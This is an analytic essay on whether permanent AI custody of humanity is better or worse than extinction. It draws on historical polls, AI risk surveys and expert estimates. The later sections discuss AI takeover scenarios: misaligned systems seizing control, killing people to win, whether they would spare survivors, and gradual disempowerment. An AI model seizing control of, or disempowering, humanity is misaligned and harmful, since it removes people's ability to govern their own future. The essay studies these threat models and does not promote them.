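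| Tolerable now, but the AI allows no more births | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | yes |

Someone who gives no weight to future people would reverse the second and third verdicts, because she considers only *a*. So two respondents could agree on everything that would happen in custody and still rank it differently.

In this example, a free future is worth 11. Custody without births, in the last row, ranks above extinction but loses 10.7 of the 11, or 97% of what extinction would lose. So a person can sincerely say that custody is better than extinction and also think the two are almost equally bad. As with Parfit's three outcomes, a survey would have to ask about the size of the difference as well as the order.

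Another problem is that extinction usually includes the respondent's own death. If the alternative to custody is that everyone dies tonight, many people will choose custody because they and their children want to live, whatever they think about humanity's future. The sterilization version of the three-outcome question suggests asking instead about a case where humanity dies out because everyone becomes sterile. If we again ignore the harm of sterility, this outcome keeps all of L, so custody is better only if bF > (1 − a)L. Someone who cares only about people now alive would then switch from custody to extinction whenever custody made life worse but still worth living, while someone who values the later future might not.

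The closest thing to a direct test is a survey described in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). In October 2023, 396 American voters used a single scale to rate the impact of AI risks including a dystopia run by AI, the collapse of civilization and human extinction. But the dystopia wasn't described as permanent. Ratings are also a poor substitute for a choice between outcomes this bad, because a voter who gives both dystopia and extinction the top rating may still firmly prefer one to the other.

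### Red or dead

In 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Gallup asked Britons, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Time, which called the question "loaded", reported that 31% chose Red, 21% chose nuclear war over communist subjugation, and 48% refused to answer.

About 60% of those who answered chose Red and about 40% chose war. We can't tell which most Britons preferred, because so many refused to answer. If everyone had answered, the share choosing war could have been anything from 21% to 69%.

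Many of the 48% may have objected to the choice itself. In the same poll, 81% put their faith in a summit meeting. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% did so and also refused to choose between Red and dead. Some experts objected to the choice too. The American diplomat George Kennan said in an interview that it was better to be Red than dead, and *Civil Defense*, an article on the new debate about protecting the population from attack, replied that the United States had so far stayed free and avoided nuclear war. A respondent who agreed would have had no reason to pick either.

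In a poll during the Berlin crisis, by contrast, 82% of Americans preferred nuclear war to communism, according to *Better Dead Than Red*, a page in an online archive about Cold War civil defence. The page doesn't name the pollster or give the wording, so this figure is less reliable than the British ones. If it is roughly right and the question was similar, the British refusals can't explain the difference between the countries, because they could have raised Britain's share to 69% at most.

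Americans may have been readier to choose war because they thought they were more likely to survive it. According to Time, only 3% of Britons thought they had a good chance of living through an all-out nuclear war. When Gallup asked Americans about their own chances several months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, 5% called them very good, 37% said 50-50 and 52% said poor. If we read these answers as chances of 90%, 50% and 10%, Americans on average gave themselves about a 30% chance of surviving.

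A 30% chance is enough to change what the answer means. Score death at 0 and a person's present life at 1, and let

- c be the value of her life under communist rule
- s be her chance of surviving the war
- w be the value of her life after it, if she survives

If she thinks only of herself, she should choose war when sw > c. With s = 0.3 and w = 2/3, she should choose it when c is below 0.2. If she thinks life under communism would be worth a tenth of her present life, she would choose war but still prefer communist rule to certain death. So an 82% majority for war is compatible with nearly every American preferring communist rule to death.

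For a Briton who gave herself a 5% chance of survival, war would be the better choice only if c were below about 0.03. So although the 21% of Britons who chose war were the smaller group, they are better evidence that some people prefer death to subjection.

Even they weren't choosing extinction, since many people at the time expected society to survive a nuclear war, at least in the United States. Gizmodo's *How Americans of the 1960s Really Felt About Nuclear Fallout Shelters* describes a Michigan State University survey of 3,514 American adults from the early 1960s. In it, 85% rejected the idea that an attack would destroy morale so badly that the country couldn't be rebuilt. In answer to a separate question, 79% agreed that law and order would return after a while. In terms of Parfit's comparison, these respondents thought of nuclear war as a catastrophe followed by recovery.

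That makes it easier to choose war. A person who is willing to die rather than submit usually expects somebody else to benefit, perhaps her grandchildren or people in a country that stays free. Extinction would leave nobody to benefit, so I expect fewer people to choose it over subjection, though anyone who finds subjection degrading in itself could still choose death.

The permanence of AI custody should have the opposite effect. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, people could hope that a revolt or help from abroad would end communist rule, which was a good reason to choose Red. Soviet communist rule did end thirty years later. AI custody would offer no such hope. The Cold War answers may therefore overstate how many people would accept permanent subjection to survive, while the first effect may make them overstate how many would choose death. There is no obvious way to correct for both.

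The two rulers also differ. People in 1961 had some idea of what communist governments did, and millions of others were already living under them, but nobody has lived under an AI system that controls everything. Some people might find AI rule worse because the ruler isn't human, while others might prefer a competent machine to a secret police. We can't tell from the old polls how common either reaction would be.

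People may also have answered insincerely for political reasons. If a government deters an attack by threatening nuclear war, citizens who say they would rather surrender make the threat less credible. An American who preferred communist rule to death could still have told a pollster the opposite, out of patriotism or because she thought talk of surrender made war more likely.

### The argument behind the slogan

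Public figures on the "Red" side were usually comparing risks. Christianity Today cites the view of the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the writer Philip Toynbee, reported in 1958, that nuclear disarmament would probably bring communist domination, but that this was preferable to the *prospect* of nuclear war. Someone who thought war unlikely could reject their conclusion without believing that domination was worse than death.

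The magazine also quoted a plainer statement from the same year, that domination is "a lesser evil" than being extinguished. It objected that people who think this way treat physical survival as the only highest good, and it called the attitude a flight from martyrdom.

The objection assumes that people under domination have nothing left but survival. People who live under oppressive governments still fall in love, raise children, write books and pray, and someone may choose domination for the sake of these things. The objection is stronger against custody in which people have nothing worthwhile to do. Its force also depends on what martyrdom is thought to achieve. Dying so that others can keep their faith or freedom works only if others survive, but a believer who thinks martyrdom is right because God asks for it may not care whether anyone does.

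### Twelve futures with AI

The Future of Life Institute, an organization that campaigns on AI risk, came closer to the subject in 2017. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, reported on the first 14,866 people to take an online survey that accompanied his book *Life 3.0*. Among other things, the survey asked which of twelve futures they preferred. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, gives short descriptions of all twelve. These are the most relevant:

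| Future | Do humans survive? | Who is in charge? | How do people feel about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | An AI that enforces strict rules | Most see it as a good thing |
| Protector god | Yes | An AI that hides itself | They feel in control, and many doubt the AI exists |
| Zookeeper | Some do | An all-powerful AI | They feel like zoo animals and lament their fate |
| 1984 | Yes | A human surveillance state | Not described |
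| Conquerors | No | An AI that gets rid of humans | – |
| Self-destruction | No | Nobody, since humans die out before building superintelligence | – |

Comparing the zookeeper with the conquerors is close to comparing permanent subjection with death, but votes for a favourite future don't show which of the two people think is worse. If everyone voted for the same utopia, the published chart would look the same whether they thought the zoo or conquest was the worst of the twelve. A few votes for either future wouldn't settle the matter, because they come from the people who like that future best and don't show how the other voters see it.

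Tegmark could have learned much more by also asking people to name the worst future or to choose between pairs of futures. Twelve futures make 66 pairs, too many to ask one person about, but comparing the zookeeper future with the conquerors future would have taken only one extra question.

Even that question would have had problems. In the zookeeper future the AI keeps only some humans, so a respondent might reasonably assume that the rest die. The short description also doesn't specify whether later generations live the same way. It does include people lamenting their fate, so respondents would have little reason to think the life might be bearable.

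The benevolent dictator and protector god scenarios are more useful for thinking about AI custody because they leave out the misery. Assuming they had read its description, people who chose the dictator accepted rule by an AI in return for a good life, and preferred it even to futures in which humans stay in charge. They may have thought humans could still remove the dictator, though, so their choice doesn't quite show that they accept AI custody. Under the protector god, people feel free but aren't. That may not bother someone who cares about feeling free, but others may care about actually being free and find the deception worse than open rule.

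The respondents were also self-selected, and probably found the survey through an interest in the book or in AI. A sample of 14,866 would normally give very precise percentages, but only for the kind of person who takes such a survey, so its size doesn't make the result representative.

### Conditions people call worse than death

People also compare death with bad ways of living when they think about illness, and they often prefer death. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients*, a review of care for people who have permanently lost their cognitive capacities, cites several studies from different cultures in which people, including physicians, considered a permanent vegetative state worse than death and a chronic minimally conscious state worse still. So some awareness of one's condition can make it seem worse, which is relevant to AI custody because people there would fully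 understand their situation. According to the review, however, "worse than death" should not be taken literally, since people who use the phrase may be expressing horror at the condition without meaning that doctors should let such patients die.

These judgments also depend on the circumstances. *Does context matter?* covers an experiment in which people in three countries made choices between descriptions of health, based on a standard questionnaire. From their choices, the researchers worked out which states of health people considered worse than being dead. They then added that the person was in palliative care, with three months to live and limited support:

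| Country | Worse than dead, no context | Worse than dead, palliative care with limited support |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 15.5% of health states | 32.5% |
| Ireland | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom | 12.2% | 24.6% |

The share at least doubled in every country, even though the health problems stayed the same. Describing the same loss of control in a friendlier or grimmer setting could easily produce a similar shift in a survey about AI custody.

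Some reasons for such judgments don't apply to the fate of humanity. *It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced* (Essel, Akweongo and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 28 people in Ghana about when they would rather die than live in poor health. One reason they gave was the financial burden on themselves and their families. A patient who dies to spare her family believes they will be better off, but extinction would leave no family to benefit, and an AI system that provides for everyone wouldn't burden anyone's family. The fear of disgrace in the title is a better parallel, since people may find it shameful to live as an AI's wards even if it treats them well.

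People can also reject survival because of what happens to others. In the Michigan State University survey, 30% of Americans said they wouldn't want to live through an attack if they knew most of their friends and neighbours were dead, while 64% disagreed. AI custody could spare those friends and neighbours, so even someone in the 30% might prefer it to surviving a nuclear war.

People may also get used to a life they dread in advance. If so, healthy people's answers would exaggerate how bad an illness or disability is for those who live with it, and free people's answers might exaggerate how bad custody would be for those who live in it. Children born in custody would have no lost freedom to miss. But if they seemed content, that would be hard to interpret, because an AI system with complete control over their upbringing could have taught them to be content.

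### Expecting AI to take control

Pollsters often ask people how likely an AI disaster is, rather than how bad it would be. In October 2025, YouGov interviewed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become so advanced that humans couldn't control it, and 53% that it would destroy humanity.

These figures measure how likely people think each outcome is, so they don't show that people worry more about losing control than about extinction. Someone could put the chance of losing control at 80% and the chance of extinction at 5%, and still worry only about extinction. The figures do imply that at least 10% of Americans called loss of control likely but did not call destruction likely. These people apparently think humans could lose control of AI and survive, which makes them a good group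 to ask about AI custody.

The percentages aren't very reliable as forecasts either. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must therefore have said that this was likely and also that AI was likely to become too intellectually advanced to control, and those answers are very hard to reconcile. People seem to have judged each statement separately, by whether it sounded plausible.

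People also don't always think of extinction as something that happens after humans lose control. In a 2023 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 5% agreed with both. They could have been thinking of people using an AI they control to kill everyone. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) supports this reading. In its September 2026 poll, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use them to harm others.

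More recent polls show that fear of AI is widespread, but they don't separate subjection from death. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In a Politico poll the same month, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

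YouGov has asked Americans separately how concerned they are about human extinction and how likely they think it is. In a poll soon after technology leaders called for a six-month pause in AI development, 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the possible end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. The age gap was smaller on the likelihood question, so asking only about likelihood would have missed much of the disagreement between younger and older Americans.

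Some surveys combine the two outcomes in one question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers estimated the chance of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). An answer of 20% could refer entirely to extinction, entirely to disempowerment or to any mixture of the two. The word "similarly" also presents the outcomes as comparable, but whether people see them that way is part of what a direct test would need to measure.

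In the October 2026 AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 American adults said it is extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to WHDH's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could call both very important without giving up anything for either, and they didn't have to say why control matters. Someone who wants humans in charge because she fears an uncontrolled AI would kill her gives the same answer as someone who would rather die than live under its rule.

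## How AI risk researchers compare disempowerment with extinction

When researchers estimate the chance that AI will end in disaster, they are usually asked about extinction and permanent disempowerment together. But a few people who work on AI risk have published separate estimates for an AI takeover and for the deaths it would cause.

### One question for two outcomes

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. The results appear in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

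Each participant received one of three questions at random. All three asked for the probability of something causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Possible cause | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

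The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of participants gave very large numbers.

The question about losing control covers fewer cases than the question about AI advances in general, since people could also cause a disaster with an AI system they fully control, for example by using it to design a virus. Estimates for the narrower question should therefore have been lower, but they were higher. Chance alone would produce a difference in means this large less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 survey found a difference in the same direction. Mentioning loss of control may have made a disaster easier to imagine. It may also have reminded people of disempowerment, while those who read the general question may have thought mostly about extinction.

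AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The Czech technology site Smartmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports a mean of 18% and a median of 10% for extinction or permanent severe disempowerment, based on 1,489 answers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports the same median for what appears to be the same survey, with a quarter of participants answering 1% or less and a quarter answering 25% or more.

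The new median of 10% is twice the 5% that participants gave for AI advances in 2023, but a small change in opinion could have produced this increase. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of participants answered 10% or more, depending on the question. Because people tend to choose round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once that share passes one half. If the 1,489 people answered the general question, the mean rose by only about two percentage points.

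Other researchers have adopted the joint wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of 89 people who chose to attend a Harvard book event in March 2026. Before and after the talk, they answered an adapted version of the question, giving a single probability covering both extinction and disempowerment. They were also asked whether reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, but that question left out disempowerment.

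### AI researchers and AI risk researchers

Most participants in the AI Impacts surveys build or study AI systems but don't specialize in their risks. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, only 10.3% of the 2023 participants said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace uses that figure as a rough upper limit on the share in the AI safety community. People who had thought about the subject only a little or very little also gave a median of 5%, so the overall median doesn't depend on a small group of worried specialists.

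That makes the survey more useful for learning what the field as a whole thinks, but less useful for learning how experts compare the two outcomes. Someone who has barely thought about smarter-than-human machines probably hasn't considered what life under one would be like, and may take "severe disempowerment" to mean mass unemployment or a loss of political influence. An AI risk researcher is more likely to have in mind Bostrom's definition, under which a catastrophe is existential if it permanently destroys most of humanity's potential.

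The estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Grace's team mentions a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million between ways of asking, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who have more practice with numbers.

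### What a joint probability can't show

When researchers give a single probability for extinction and disempowerment combined, readers can't tell how much of it belongs to each. Separate probabilities wouldn't show how bad the researchers think each outcome is. For example, a researcher who puts AI custody at 9% and extinction at 1% may still think extinction is a hundred times worse.

Another problem is that the word "similarly" makes the probability depend on the researcher's values. Two researchers could agree on every forecast, putting extinction at 4% and a comfortable form of AI custody at 8%, and still give different answers. One who thinks comfortable custody is far less severe than extinction would leave it out and answer 4%. One who thinks losing control forever is about as severe as extinction would add the two and answer 12%.

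In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart say that participants estimated the chance of "outcomes as bad as human extinction". That is a fair summary if everyone took "similarly severe" literally. But if some participants simply added their estimates for extinction and for any permanent loss of control, they did not judge how bad that loss would be, and the summary wrongly implies that they did.

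Another question in the same survey offers a weak clue. Participants imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, well below the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances.

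If everyone thought disempowerment was extremely bad, the 9% for extremely bad outcomes should have been at least as high as the 16.2%, especially since the question behind the 9% assumes that very powerful AI exists. So perhaps some participants expect forms of disempowerment that they don't consider extremely bad. But people may also give a higher number when they consider a single frightening outcome than when they have to divide the probability between good and bad ones. The medians were the same, so the gap comes mainly from people with high estimates. Each participant answered both kinds of question, so Grace's team could check whether the same people gave a high number for disempowerment and a low one for extremely bad outcomes.

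Critics have objected to other parts of the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who declined to take part, argues that the questions promote the idea of AI as an existential threat. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions about extinction don't specify how it would happen.

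Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask them. That is a good reason to ask about existential risk, but it doesn't answer van Erven's complaint, which also applies to the joint wording. Specifying a mechanism would often settle whether anyone survives. For example, an engineered virus might kill everyone, but a gradual transfer of decisions to machines might not cause any deaths.

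The joint question is still useful because it captures the worry of people who expect something irreversible but don't know what form it would take. A question about extinction alone would also miss people who mainly fear losing control. But AI Impacts already randomly assigns different questions to different respondents, so it could easily ask one group about extinction and another about permanent loss of control with most people still alive.

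### How "existential risk" becomes "extinction"

In everyday English, an existential threat to a company or a country is a threat to its existence. Readers who don't know Bostrom's definition will probably take an existential risk to humanity to mean extinction.

News coverage encourages that reading. According to Scientific American, the headlines about the 2023 survey all reported some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Half of the participants did give a probability of 5% or more, but the question was about extinction or disempowerment. Grace's team uses similar shorthand in its report, which puts the questions that combine the two outcomes under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?"

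In September 2026, a headline again presented a warning about loss of control as a warning about extinction. Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a well-known AI risk researcher, as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano may well think that such a loss of control could lead to extinction, but the quoted words don't mention extinction.

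Other AI risk researchers estimate the chance of extinction specifically. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, believes there is about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Smartmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives extinction at least a 10% chance, a number he finds absurdly high.

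These figures only set a lower limit on what the same people would answer to the AI Impacts question. If Irving thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone dies, he has to put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 50% or more. His estimate could be 55% or 90%, depending on how likely he thinks it is that people survive without control. A joint estimate sets only an upper limit on the chance of extinction. It therefore makes little sense to combine the two kinds of estimate in one ranking of who is most worried.

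### Researchers who separate takeover from death

Christiano separated the outcomes in *My views on "doom"*, a post from April 2023. He distinguished dying from having a bad future, and described an AI takeover as a future in which AI systems govern the world without sharing human values or caring much about helping people. His estimates, which he said were very rough, included:

- an AI takeover: 22%
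- most people dying because of a takeover: 11%
- most people dying for other reasons soon after the arrival of powerful AI, such as a more destructive war: 9%
- humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in some other way, for example by creating a permanent dystopia: 15%

The 11% is part of the 22%, so his total for an irreversibly spoiled future was 22 + 9 + 15 = 46%. Outcomes in which most people die make up 20 of those 46 percentage points, and outcomes in which most people survive make up the other 26. His figure for extinction would be lower than 20%, since "most people" isn't everyone. Reporting the 46% as his probability of extinction would therefore overstate it by more than a factor of two.

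He also compared the value of the outcomes, but without giving numbers. He thought that a takeover would be pretty bad in expectation because humanity would have given up control of its destiny, but that the resulting world might not be objectively terrible.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that if misaligned AI systems take over, about half of the people alive at the time die in expectation, and the chance of literal extinction is about 25%. Extinction accounts for half of those expected deaths, so in the 75% of takeovers that humanity survives, about a third of people die on average ((50% − 25%) / 75%).

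On those numbers, a typical takeover that leaves survivors would still be one of the deadliest events in history. Comparing extinction with life under AI control is therefore too simple, because how bad a takeover would be depends on both how many people die and what happens to the survivors.

Greenblatt discusses three ways in which a takeover could kill people. AI systems might kill them in order to win. Their industry might later grow until the Earth is no longer habitable, even if the systems aren't hostile to humans. Or they might want people dead. The main reason to think people might survive is that keeping them alive would use almost none of a very powerful AI system's resources. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so even a slight concern for people might be enough to save them.

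Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for more than twenty years that advanced AI could be deadly, rejects that argument. In 2024 he compared the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth to the same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which is about $77. Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because it is a tiny part of his fortune. People who agree with the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have little reason to separate takeover from extinction, because they expect one to lead to the other.

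The analogy works against the claim that an AI system would spare people just because it would give up little by doing so. It is weaker against Christiano and Greenblatt, who rely on the possibility that AI systems will care at least a little, because rich people do give small sums to strangers they care slightly about. So the disagreement is mostly about whether training on human data, or some advantage from bargaining with humans or other agents, would give an AI system any reason to spare people. Nobody has good evidence on how a system that powerful would behave.

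Disempowerment may also happen without a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. They count a permanent loss of this kind as an existential catastrophe. Krueger told the L.A. Times that "we are handing over more and more power" to AI as it automates more of the economy and society. Nobody has to die at any particular step, but people without influence may eventually be unable to protect themselves.

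### Why longtermists group the two outcomes

In the earlier algebra, L is the value of present people's remaining lives, F is the value of a later future in which humanity is free, and r is the share of F that survives a near-extinction catastrophe. If AI custody leaves present lives as good as they would have been but preserves only a share k of F, its value is L + kF.

Consider a longtermist for whom F is 1,000 times L, and someone who counts only people alive now, so that F is zero for her. They agree that k is 0.01 and r is 0.9:

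| Outcome | Value left | Longtermist | Counts only people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | L + F | 1,001 | 1 |
| 80% die | 0.2L + rF | 900.2 | 0.2 |
| AI custody | L + kF | 11 | 1 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under custody, the longtermist loses 990 of the 1,001 units she would lose through extinction, or 99%. She would naturally put the two in the same category and treat the death of 80% of humanity, though terrible, as a different kind of disaster. The biggest drop in her column is from 900.2 to 11, where recovery stops being possible.

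For the other person, custody is no loss, and the death of 80% is nearly as bad as extinction. She considers custody better than the near-extinction catastrophe, while the longtermist considers it far worse. Her column is extreme, because custody would probably also make present lives worse and she might value freedom for its own sake. But many people who care mainly about those now living would rank the outcomes in the same order.

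Many longtermists think the most important line is between outcomes humanity can recover from and outcomes it can't. In Parfit's comparison, the line falls between survival and extinction, because his three outcomes don't include one in which people survive but permanently lose most of their future.

A longtermist can group custody with extinction and still care a lot about the difference between them. In her column, extinction is 11 units worse than custody, compared with 1 unit for the person who counts only people alive now. The 11 units look small to her only next to the 990 already lost under custody. If she had to choose between the two, with no chance of a free future, she should very strongly prefer custody.

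The result depends heavily on k, and AI risk researchers don't have to agree that k is close to zero. If value grows in proportion to the resources people can use, k is tiny when humanity is confined to the Earth and AI systems take the rest of the universe, even if life on Earth is pleasant. Someone who doesn't think a larger civilization is better could reasonably choose a much higher k. The laypeople who slightly preferred a civilization of one billion to an equally happy one of ten billion might think that a prosperous Earth preserves most of what matters. Someone else might value self-government so much that they would put k near zero even for a large and happy civilization under AI control.

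The cause of extinction also matters. After an AI takeover, AI systems continue to operate whether or not humans survive, whereas a natural pandemic that kills everyone may leave no civilization behind. If what the AI systems do has some value of its own, adding that value to both the custody row and the row for extinction by AI leaves the gap between them unchanged but makes both better than extinction by disease. Beckstead counts valuable successors as part of humanity, so he would have to decide whether these systems qualify.

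The disagreement also affects which work seems worth doing. With the longtermist's numbers, preventing a one-percentage-point chance of AI custody is worth 9.9 units (1% of 990), while changing a one-point chance of extinction by AI into a one-point chance of custody is worth 0.11. She should therefore try to prevent takeovers, unless getting AI systems to spare people is about ninety times easier. For the person who counts only those alive now, preventing custody is worth nothing and changing extinction into custody is worth 0.01.

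Greenblatt wrote that on typical worldviews, moderate disagreements about how many people a takeover would kill shouldn't change anyone's actions much. That seems right for a longtermist who thinks k is small. But for someone mainly concerned with people alive today, the number of deaths is most of what she needs to know about a takeover.
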